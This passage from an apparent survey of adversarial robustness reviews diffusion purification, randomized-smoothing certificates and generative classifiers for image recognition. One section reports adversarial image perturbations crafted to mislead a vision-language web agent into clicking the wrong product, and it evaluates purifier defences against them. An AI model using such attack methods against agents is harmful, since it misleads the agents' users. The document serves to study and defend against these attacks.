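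Liu and Wei seem to overstate their case when they describe the whole difference between known and unknown noise as gradient masking. A defence could toss a coin to choose between two classifiers, each with a different weakness. If the attacker's budget is large enough to exploit either weakness but not both, an attacker who knows the result of the toss always wins. The randomness gives real protection against an attacker who must commit to one change before the toss, because they can win only half the time, however good their gradients are.

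The drop from 59.3% to 23.7% may therefore reflect both real protection and weaknesses in the attack. Better attacks on unknown noise can separate these two effects, and DiffPure's results under corrected gradients suggest that the weaknesses were large. But some robustness remained under the majority vote, and Kassis and colleagues also attribute it to randomness. The next section covers proofs of robustness that depend on randomness.

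### Shrinking the attack without restoring the image

A purifier can restore an image's label without recovering the original image. Liu and Wei found that purification usually moves the attacked image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance between attacked images and their originals was about 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. A measure of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew when the purifier used no random noise in the reverse process, though only to 2.81.

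Most of this movement has nothing to do with the attack. The purifier's randomness had about 170 times as much effect on the output as small differences between inputs did. Such movement affects a classifier fairly little, and the classifier labelled 86% of purified clean images correctly.

The effect on the attack itself becomes visible only when the noise is fixed. Define the compression rate as the length of a change after purification divided by its length before:

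$$\frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

For random changes η of the size attackers may use, this averaged 0.231. The purifier moved a whole cloud of nearby images to a new place and shrank it to less than a quarter of its former size.

If purification multiplies every change by 0.231, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can do no more than an attacker on the bare classifier with a budget of about 1.8/255. The robust accuracy of the whole pipeline should then equal the share of images that the bare classifier would still get right under that smaller attack. Liu and Wei used this method to predict 26.0% for the DiffPure-type purifier and measured 23.7%. They predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9% for a version with no noise at the start, and predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9% for one with a fixed path back.

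More noise shrank the changes further. Increasing the added noise from 10 steps to 150 lowered the compression rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%. This is fairly strong evidence that purifiers offer some protection beyond their randomness.

The predictions for the two better purifiers were somewhat too high. This makes sense because the rate is an average over random changes, and an attacker can look for changes that shrink less. In Liu and Wei's analysis of bell-shaped data, a purifier shrinks changes strongly in directions where photographs vary little and barely shrinks them where photographs vary a lot. The formula v/(v + σ²) for the ideal denoiser gives much the same result. This pattern also fits the success of the low-frequency attack, since natural photographs vary a lot in their broad patterns of light and colour.

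In the same study, Liu and Wei took 1,000 images and gradually turned a change of constant length from a random direction towards the one that PGD had found. The classifier's accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped sharply. They take this as evidence that the errors fill one large, continuous cap around the attack direction, rather than tiny scattered pockets as was once guessed. In thousands of dimensions, a random change would rarely land in such a cap. If they are right, the defence has to rely on the denoiser, because a little noise alone is unlikely to move an attacked image out of the cap.

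### Are realistic reconstructions harder to attack?

Räber and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on compressors that contain no randomness. Some compressors are designed only to keep the reconstruction close to the original, which tends to blur it. Others are also designed to make it look like a real photograph, and they fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. One model, CRDR, can do either, depending on a setting.

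Under a 400-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the classifier correctly labelled 7.68% of ImageNet photographs with CRDR at its low-realism setting and 19.22% at its high-realism setting. At 8/255, the figures were 1.52% and 6.46%. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic detail keeps the image within the range the classifier was trained on and obscures the attack. They do not think gradient masking explains the difference, because the loss around an image was no more jagged at the high setting than at the low one.

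Part of the gain comes from better recognition, since high realism raised accuracy without an attack from 46.14% to 62.02%. But the share of those correct answers that stayed correct under the attack at 4/255 also rose, from about 17% to 31%. The number of attack steps mattered just as much. With only ten steps, the high-realism setting seemed to keep 36.10% accuracy.

Randomness cannot explain these results, because the compressors always give the same output for the same image, so the randomness account is at best incomplete. Evidence from diffusion models also counts against the realism account. Liu and Wei compared several purifiers and amounts of noise, and found no consistent relationship between robustness and the FID of purified images, a common measure of realism. A realistic compressor might also shrink attacks more than a blurry one, in which case compression of the image space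 would explain both sets of results. Measuring the compression rate of CRDR at its two settings would test this.

Räber and colleagues tried adding realism to classifiers that were already robust. They placed CRDR in front of 11 leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard, and accuracy fell for every one.

### What response maps show

Wang and colleagues drew maps of how purifiers respond to small changes at each point of an image. They averaged ten purifications of a photograph to get a baseline. Then they shifted every colour value up or down at random by 16/255, averaged ten more purifications, and did this five times. They sorted each location by its output:

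- purified, if the output never moved by more than 2/255
- smooth, if it moved further than that in the same direction every time, although the input had moved both ways
- sensitive, in all other cases.

The maps had few purified locations and many smooth ones, whereas a purifier that restored the original would produce mostly purified ones. Wang and colleagues infer that purification rarely reverses a change and usually weakens or redirects it. This agrees with the distances that Liu and Wei measured, and both results contradict the simple view that denoising returns an attacked image to the original.

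However, the purifier's randomness may have produced some of the smooth locations. Judging from the distances in Liu and Wei's study, purified copies of one CIFAR-10 image vary by about 0.06 per colour value. Averaging ten copies reduces this variation to about 0.019, which is still more than twice the threshold of 2/255. All five comparisons use the same baseline. If the six averages differ only by chance, the baseline will be the highest or lowest one time in three, and the output would then seem to move in the same direction in all five comparisons. Wang and colleagues used larger photographs, whose purified copies may vary by a different amount, so this calculation casts some doubt on their result without refuting it.

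The maps also showed that blurring, compression and diffusion defences were sensitive in overlapping locations, which suggested that an attack on one would work on the others. Wang and colleagues tested this with a diffusion purifier that takes only three denoising steps. They computed attacks through it with a budget of 4/255 and submitted the results to other purifiers without adjusting them. DiffPure mislabelled 63.6% of these images, compared with 6.0% when the attack ignored purification. The figure was 91.2% for SSNI, a newer purifier that chooses a noise level for each image. An attacker who knows that a denoiser is present therefore doesn't need to know which one it is.

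### A test on web pages read by AI agents

Almost all of these tests use small photographs and a classifier. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead studied software agents that look at a web page and choose what to click. Their agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. The agent sees a shop page with five products and has to pick the requested one. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and may shift each colour value by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the full range. Such changes are visible, but people could still identify the products.

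The main purifier in the test, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the parts of the page that seem to affect the model's output most. Lin and colleagues ran it with four denoising steps on overlapping tiles to keep the page at full resolution. They also tested a version that adds more noise to the rest of the page instead, a purifier with one noise level for the whole page, and some alternatives that need less compute.

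Attackers who knew the agent but not the purifier did poorly against Divide-and-Conquer and the single noise level. They did much better against SSNI and DiffCAP, another diffusion purifier that chooses its noise level from the image. Attackers who knew the purifier started from the same attack and improved it with 60 gradient steps computed through the defence. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with 95% intervals in brackets.

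| Defence | Attacker knows the defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 60 |
| One noise level for the whole page | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 60 |
| SSNI | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) | 45.0 (25.0–65.0) | 20 |
| Random noise without denoising | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) | 60 |
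| DiffCAP | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) | 25.0 (10.0–45.0) | 20 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 60 |

Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy under attack fell by 30 points when the attacker knew about the defence. It still did far better than JPEG compression, even though both reduced accuracy on unattacked pages by 3.0 points. Adding noise without removing it gave little protection, so the denoiser must contribute to the defence.

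The adaptive results probably overstate the diffusion purifiers' robustness. The attack averaged over only two draws of noise per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128, and Lin and colleagues describe these values as upper bounds. This matters most for the version with more noise. It may be more robust because the noise covers more of the attack, or it may only seem so because the extra noise made a gradient based on two draws less reliable. We can't tell which from the table. That version also lost more accuracy on unattacked pages (5.3 points).

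The purifier left much of the attack in place here too. For broad, low-frequency changes, a median of 91% of the energy (the squared length of the change) remained in the photo after Divide-and-Conquer. The agent still chose correctly on most of the pages when the attacker did not know about the defence.

### What defenders can answer

Attacks on diffusion purifiers take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet photographs with 200 steps and 20 draws. This is a serious obstacle for researchers who want to test a defence properly, but less of one for an attacker with a single image, who would need about 1.3 hours on one card at that rate. Wang and colleagues computed attacks through their three-step purifier in 2.3 minutes each.

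A majority vote also increases the defender's computation. DiffPure runs its denoiser about 100 times for one CIFAR-10 image, so a vote over 128 copies takes about 12,800 runs. The vote protects images for which most copies are classified correctly, but it did not stop the low-frequency attack.

Another option is to add extra random steps to the reverse process. In an early test by Liu and colleagues, this improved robust accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy. They attribute the gain to the higher variance of the attacker's gradients. An attacker can reduce that variance by averaging over more random draws, so a test with a fixed number of draws will overstate the benefit.

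Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping the purifier's random process private, so that attackers cannot compute its gradients exactly. The transfer results are a reason not to rely on this, because attackers in that experiment defeated purifiers they had no access to.

Training the denoiser on attacks addresses the weakness more directly. Liu and colleagues do this with adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), which starts from an existing diffusion model and repeats two steps. It first searches for a change that makes a classifier mislabel the denoised image. It then adds that change to the usual noise and trains the denoiser to recover the clean image from the mixture.

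Ordinary attacks look unlike Gaussian noise, which could confuse the model. ADDT therefore keeps only the order of the values in the attack. It draws as many Gaussian numbers, sorts them, and puts the largest where the attack had its largest value, the second largest where it had its second largest, and so on. The result ε′ goes into the training image as

$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;n + \lambda\,\varepsilon'\Big),$$

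where n is ordinary Gaussian noise. The weight λ is at most 0.3, so the attack supplies no more than 9% of the noise's variance. Without the reordering, the quality of the generated images suffered more, with an FID of 13.6 instead of 5.2. The original model had 3.2.

On CIFAR-10, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under 20 steps of PGD and from 48.93% to 55.76% under 200 steps. Clean accuracy did not fall. The denoiser also protected classifiers it was not trained with. It helped even when the attacker knew all the random numbers, which suggests that it removed more of the attack rather than just obscuring the gradients.

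In a control experiment with a smaller diffusion model, extra training raised robust accuracy only when it used changes aimed at the classifier's label. Those changes raised it from 47.27% to 51.46%. Extra training on clean images left it at 47.27%, and training on changes that maximised the denoiser's squared error lowered it to 46.97%. This supports Gu and Rigazio's suspicion that denoisers have blind spots because their training ignores the classification task.

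The gain was much smaller on ImageNet's larger photographs, where ADDT raised robust accuracy under the stronger attack only from 35.31% to 35.83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that ADDT may need larger models and much more data on ImageNet, as adversarial training of classifiers does.

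## Can denoising guarantee a correct label?

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, whereas randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. This method labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. Denoising the copies before labelling them can make the vote more accurate, and the theorem still holds.

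### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f. Their smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise changes the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \sigma n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Suppose f gives the winning label with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

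$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in L2 distance, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius.

If an attacker moves the image x by δ before the defender adds noise, the worst possible f gives the winning label as rarely as possible around x + δ while still giving it with probability p around x. Its errors therefore lie where noise around x + δ lands much more often than noise around x. The ratio between the two bell curves of noise depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. So the worst f has a flat boundary at a right angle to δ, with the winning label on the near side and errors on the far side.

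For f to be right with probability p around x, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attack uses up a length ‖δ‖ of that distance, and the winning label's probability falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In this worst case, the label's share of the votes stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R, so the label still wins. Any other f gives the label at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius cannot be certified from p and σ alone.

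With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each value by about 0.4/255 gives an L2 length of 0.64. That change is a tenth of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius would cover a change of about 3/255 to every value.

The noise is far longer than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, its typical length on the larger image is about 194, more than the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

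The formula also applies to DiffPure if a defender takes a vote over its answers. DiffPure adds noise of about σ = 0.17 on CIFAR-10, so a label that wins 99% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.40. That is less than the usual L2 limit of 0.5, and much less than the 1.74 needed to cover every change within the per-pixel limit of 8/255.

### How many copies does it take?

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a small batch of noisy copies to guess the winning label, and a larger batch to find a lower bound on its probability. They allow a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure abstains and gives no label.

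Even if all n copies get the same label, the bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$, because a classifier with a slightly lower p could also have produced a unanimous vote by luck. This sets a maximum radius for each number of copies:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
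| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

To cover every change of up to 4/255 per value on a 224×224 image, the radius would have to be about 6.1. With σ = 1, certifying that radius requires classifying about 12 billion noisy copies without a single error. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies, so at that rate 12 billion would take about five months.

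Giving a label without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

More noise raises the maximum radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues trained a standard ImageNet classifier on noisy photographs and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. A radius of 3.0 required four times as much noise, and certified accuracy fell to 12%.

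### Where the denoiser comes in

An ordinary classifier is not trained on images with this much noise and mislabels most of them. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed such a classifier on ImageNet and got a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5. When they placed a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier, certified accuracy rose to 33%.

The theorem still holds because it allows any f, so the denoiser and the classifier can count as one function. Here the denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added, whereas in purification it must undo an attack. Salman and colleagues say explicitly that they don't intend their denoiser to remove adversarial changes. The denoiser may still fail on some inputs, but these reduce the radius only if random noise produces them often enough to lower p, which the defender can measure by counting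 votes.

The toy classifier with 1,001 coordinates shows what the denoiser contributes. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing does not change a linear two-class classifier, so the toy classifier's certified radius is its distance to the boundary, $1/\sqrt{1 + 1{,}000 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.30$. The attack that shifted 1,000 coordinates by 0.02 has length 0.63, so smoothing alone cannot stop it. The ideal denoiser sets those 1,000 coordinates to zero and preserves the sign of the first coordinate. The noisy copy then gets the correct label with probability Φ(1/σ), and the certified radius is σ × 1/σ = 1 at every noise level.

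Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers to produce images that the classifier gives the same label as the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, this led to higher certified accuracy than training to minimise squared error, which further supports Gu and Rigazio's suspicion about denoisers trained only to reconstruct images.

A denoiser can also protect a classifier that belongs to someone else. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with substitute classifiers, then used the denoisers to protect four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's, without access to the services' networks.

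### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a published diffusion model. They find the point in the forward process where the noise level matches σ, scale the noisy image to match the model's input at that point, and run the model once. A published classifier then labels the result.

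On ImageNet, this method had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method, and 54.3% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 44.6%. In the paper's own comparison table, it was slightly behind the best earlier methods at 1.5 and 2.0, and about 10 points behind at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, after the classifier was trained further on denoised images, certified accuracy was 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0.

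Part of the improvement comes from better classifiers trained on larger image collections. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and no further training, certified accuracy at 0.5 was 55.7% instead of 63.0%. Further training on denoised images raised it to 63.8%, so most of the disadvantage arose because the classifier had not been trained on the denoiser's output.

Running the diffusion model for one step instead of hundreds saves compute, since each certificate requires thousands of noisy copies, and it also improves accuracy. A single step returns a blurred but mostly faithful image. The full reverse process adds fresh noise at each step and has to generate new detail to replace what the noise destroyed. Carlini and colleagues show examples in which the result looks more like a photograph but no longer shows the original object.

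The randomness seems to matter more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding fresh noise. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, one classifier labelled 53.8% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 35.8% after a single step. They didn't report certified accuracies for this sampler, which runs the denoiser 35 times per copy.

Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps, even if the defence uses only one. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser on σ = 0.5 alone, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of its outputs at that level. With a denoiser trained on a diffusion model's full range of noise levels, the classifier correctly labelled 72.3%.

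### Voting before the vote

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random reverse process but runs it many times. For each noisy copy, it draws 40 clean images in ten steps each, labels them all and takes a majority vote. The winning label counts as one vote in the smoothing procedure. The majority vote reduces the extra errors from drawing a single clean image at random.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row.

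| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (classifier trained on noise) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues (special denoiser) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues (diffusion model, one step) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| The same method, re-run by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

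The re-run is the fairer comparison for DensePure, and its average gain is about 7 points. Taking more steps raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without. This fits Carlini and colleagues' view that the harm to the classifier comes from random detail.

An inner vote reduces accuracy on difficult images where a wrong label is already ahead, as does the majority vote over DiffPure's answers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compared one vote with five on 250 ImageNet photographs and found that five votes raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

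Xiao and colleagues also analysed which attacks an ideal purifier would undo if it always returned the most probable clean image. The original $x_0$ beats a rival image x′ with another label as long as the attacked image $x_a$ satisfies

$$(x_a - x_0)\cdot(x' - x_0) < \sigma^2 \log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')} + \frac{\|x' - x_0\|^2}{2}.$$

If the original image and its rival are equally probable, the attacker has to move more than halfway towards the rival, and further still if the original lies in a denser region. The purifier doesn't need to recover $x_0$, since any image with the same label will do. This is the clearest link between data density and successful denoising, but it assumes the true density, which no trained model has. The certified accuracies in the table are based on Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which does not need this assumption.

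DensePure is extremely slow because it uses the denoiser 400 times for every noisy copy, in 40 runs of ten steps. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single denoising step took 553 seconds for 10,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph, while classifying them took 11 seconds. At that rate, DensePure would need about two and a half days per photograph.

DiffSmooth therefore repeats only the steps that take less compute. It denoises each copy once, adds several new draws of weaker noise to the result, and averages the confidences of a classifier trained on noisy images. The added noise helps because such a classifier works best on inputs like those in its training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best noise-trained classifier had a certified accuracy of 63.2% without a denoiser. Putting a denoiser in front of noise-trained classifiers gave 55.0%, while DiffSmooth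 reached 65.6%, only 2.4 points above the best noise-trained classifier.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report that DiffSmooth raises the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. DensePure had already reported 54.6%, so DiffSmooth's advantage at this radius is its speed.

Diffusion denoisers were still the usual starting point in 2025, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its classifiers on them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the remaining errors to the denoiser, which misjudges the noise and so gives the classifier slightly unfamiliar images. Its remedy is to train the classifier on deliberately chosen errors in the noise estimate. The paper claims the best certified L2 results so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (The next section covers certificates for diffusion models that do the classifying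 themselves.)

### What can an attacker still do?

A stronger attack cannot break a valid certificate, because the theorem covers every change shorter than R, including those found with exact gradients through the denoiser. The theorem makes no assumption about gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the certified result in the way it inflated the results for Defense-GAN and MimicDiffusion.

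However, the theorem applies only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance, because a vote over copies with known noise is an ordinary deterministic classifier. The 0.1% chance of an unlucky sample also remains.

A certified radius guarantees that the label stays the same for nearby images, but the label may still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, it can certify "cat" with a large radius. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the true labels of test images, but someone who receives a new image doesn't know its true label. An attacker with a large enough budget could therefore look for an image that has both the wrong label and a large radius.

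Near the edge of the radius, an attacker may be unable to change the winning label but can make the vote almost even. Cohen and colleagues point out that the procedure would then often abstain. Abstaining is safer than a wrong answer in some applications, but it still lets an attacker stop the system from working.

The guarantee also doesn't cover many changes that people hardly notice. Brightening every value of a 224×224 photograph by 4/255 moves it an L2 distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The low-frequency attack on DiffPure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack's perceptual limit did not keep changes within a certified radius.

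On CIFAR-10, certificates reach the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, but only for a minority of images. Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of up to 27.0% at a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover every change within that limit. On ImageNet, the largest radius in the table covers changes of only up to 2/255 per value, and DensePure certifies about a quarter of the images at that radius.

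### Does the guarantee shrink as images grow?

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit on the per-pixel guarantee that applies to every noise distribution. For the guarantee to hold for any base classifier, the noise in almost every pixel must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d, where ε is the per-pixel limit and d is the number of values in the image. They conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the image as d grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that Gaussian noise is already close to the best choice for limiting the effect of dimension.

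How much this limit matters depends on what the extra pixels contain. Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, so the noise must double too. But if the larger image is only an enlarged copy, averaging each block of four pixels returns the noise to its original level without losing any detail. Cohen and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. The limit is more serious when the label depends on details visible only at high resolution, because the extra noise hides them.

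There is less agreement about L2 changes. The formula for R does not contain d, but *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the radius that falls as 1/√d. Xia, Yu and colleagues split an image into two smaller ones with m and n values, smooth each separately and obtain a bound that falls as 1/√m + 1/√n. For two equal halves, this is about 2.8 times as large as 1/√d.

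Another approach assumes that images lie near a manifold and reduces the number of dimensions before classification. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this among the few attempts to overcome the problem. A good denoiser does something similar. In the toy example, adding more unused coordinates would keep shrinking the undefended classifier's radius, but with the ideal denoiser the radius would stay at 1.

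## Can the denoiser do the classifying itself?

After purification, an ordinary classifier still labels the image, and any part of the attack that survives denoising can still fool it. A generative classifier replaces the ordinary one. It models what images of each class look like and picks the class under which the submitted image is most probable. An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, such as cats and dogs, so it may confidently label static as one or the other. A generative classifier could in principle assign static a low probability under every class.

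The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

Here p(x | y) is the density of images of class y, and p(y) is how common the class is. If all classes are equally common, the predicted class is the one with the highest p(x | y). The model has to evaluate every class separately, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out.

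### Denoising under each label

A diffusion model does not give p(x | y) directly, but many diffusion models accept a label as an extra input. With the label "cat", the model removes noise on the assumption that there is a cat underneath, and it should make larger errors if the picture shows a truck. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the usual procedure. One adds random noise n to the image, has the model predict that noise under each label, and repeats this with other draws and noise levels. The class with the lowest average error wins. In symbols, the error for class y is

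$$E_y = \mathbb{E}_{n,\sigma}\Big[w_\sigma\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x + \sigma n,\, \sigma,\, y) - n\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $w_\sigma$ is the weight of each noise level. Up to a small constant, $-E_y$ is a lower bound on log p(x | y). If the bound is tight and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-E_y}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k}}.$$

The weighted errors in this example are invented:

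| Noise level | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Medium | 30.1 | 31.9 | 33.7 |
| High | 47.9 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| Average | 30.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 |

The formula gives the cat a probability of 71%, the dog 26% and the truck 4%. Another image with average errors of 300, 301 and 303 would get exactly the same probabilities, even though it fits all three classes very badly, because the formula uses only the differences between the errors. A generative classifier's errors therefore contain information about whether an image fits any of the classes, but Bayes' rule discards it, so using it requires a separate check.

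The toy example with 1,001 coordinates shows why this kind of classifier might resist attacks. Given the label +1, the ideal denoiser always returns +1 in the first coordinate and zero in the rest. Its error is the squared distance between that output and the input, divided by σ². Shifting the 1,000 unused coordinates by 0.02 adds 0.4/σ² to the error for both labels. At σ = 0.5, the errors for +1 and −1 rise from 0 and 16 to 1.6 and 17.6, so the difference between them stays the same and the classification doesn't change.

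A trained denoiser can still misclassify an input if the unused coordinates leak into its first output, as in the earlier example. If an attacker changes those coordinates so that the leak adds 2, the first output is +3 under the label +1 and +1 under the label −1. The output for the wrong label now matches the input's first coordinate, so the classifier chooses −1.

### Digits, and then photographs

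In the earliest test, adversarial examples fooled a generative model that did its own classifying. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that labels MNIST digits without a separate classifier on top. The model's error rate rose from 0.88% on ordinary digits to 97.5% when the attack shifted each pixel value by 0.25.

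The same paper also tried a very simple network whose confidence in a class falls with distance from a learned centre. It mislabelled 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Low confidence is desirable on unfamiliar inputs, but such a network hardly generalises to digits that differ from its centres.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, got much better results with analysis by synthesis (ABS), which uses ten small generative models, each trained on one digit. To label an image, ABS searches each model for the generated digit that best explains the image. Each search starts from the best of 8,000 random points and refines it with 50 gradient steps. ABS then compares the ten results.

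To handle images that fit no class, Schott and colleagues also added a small constant η to every class's likelihood before normalising. With η = $e^{-35}$, the cat's probability in the invented example would stay at 70%, but the image with errors around 300 would get one third for every class. When they started from noise and searched for images that ABS labelled with over 90% confidence, they did not get the unrecognisable patterns that fooled ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

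The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits that each classifier labelled correctly after the strongest of many attacks. In the last column, ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Attacker's limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length of 1.5 | 8 | 35 | 80 | 39 |
| 0.3 per pixel | 0 | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| 12 pixels, any change | 19 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

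ABS was clearly the most robust against L2 changes, and the altered digits that fooled it often looked halfway between two digits to people too. Under the per-pixel limit, it failed unless pixels were first rounded to black or white. Rounding alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy there from 0% to 64%, so much of ABS's robustness under this limit comes from MNIST digits already being almost pure black and white.

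The search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, so Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need no gradients, and designed an attack specifically for ABS. They also derived a lower bound on the L2 change needed to fool it. The bound averaged 0.69, assuming the search finds the best explanation. ABS worked poorly on photographs, with a preliminary version labelling only 54% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

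### Why photographs are harder

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that a generative classifier can be almost perfect by the usual measure and still fail on nearly half of its inputs after a small change to them. The example has two classes in d dimensions. Class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, with a tiny share inside the ball of radius 1. Class B lies almost entirely in a distant shell, with an even smaller share inside the ball. The model matches B exactly but spreads A evenly over the ball and the thin shell around it.

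With d = 500 and Δ = 0.1, practically all the volume is in the shell, so the model gives A a share of only about 2 × $10^{-21}$ inside the ball. If the true shares are one in 10,000 for A and one in ten million for B, a point inside the ball is 1,000 times as likely to be an A as a B, but the model rates B about 5 × $10^{13}$ times as likely as A. An attacker can take almost any A, move it inwards by at most 0.1 and get the label B. The model also gives the altered point a higher likelihood than the original, so a check for improbable inputs would not catch it. Yet the relative entropy between the data and the model is only about 0.002, because so few real points lie inside the ball.

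The example is artificial, but Fetaya and colleagues found a related weakness in how such models learn. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while their model needed roughly 10,700 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image. A model trained only to assign high probability to images therefore scores almost as well if it ignores the label. Trained that way, their model classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the label more weight in training raised accuracy to 84.0% but made the density estimates worse.

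The same imbalance makes a wrong label hard to notice. A ten-class model is 99.999% sure of its answer if the image is a million times as probable under the correct class as under any other. A factor of a million is only about 20 bits, and the log-likelihood varies much more than that from one photograph to the next, so an image paired with the wrong label does not look like an outlier.

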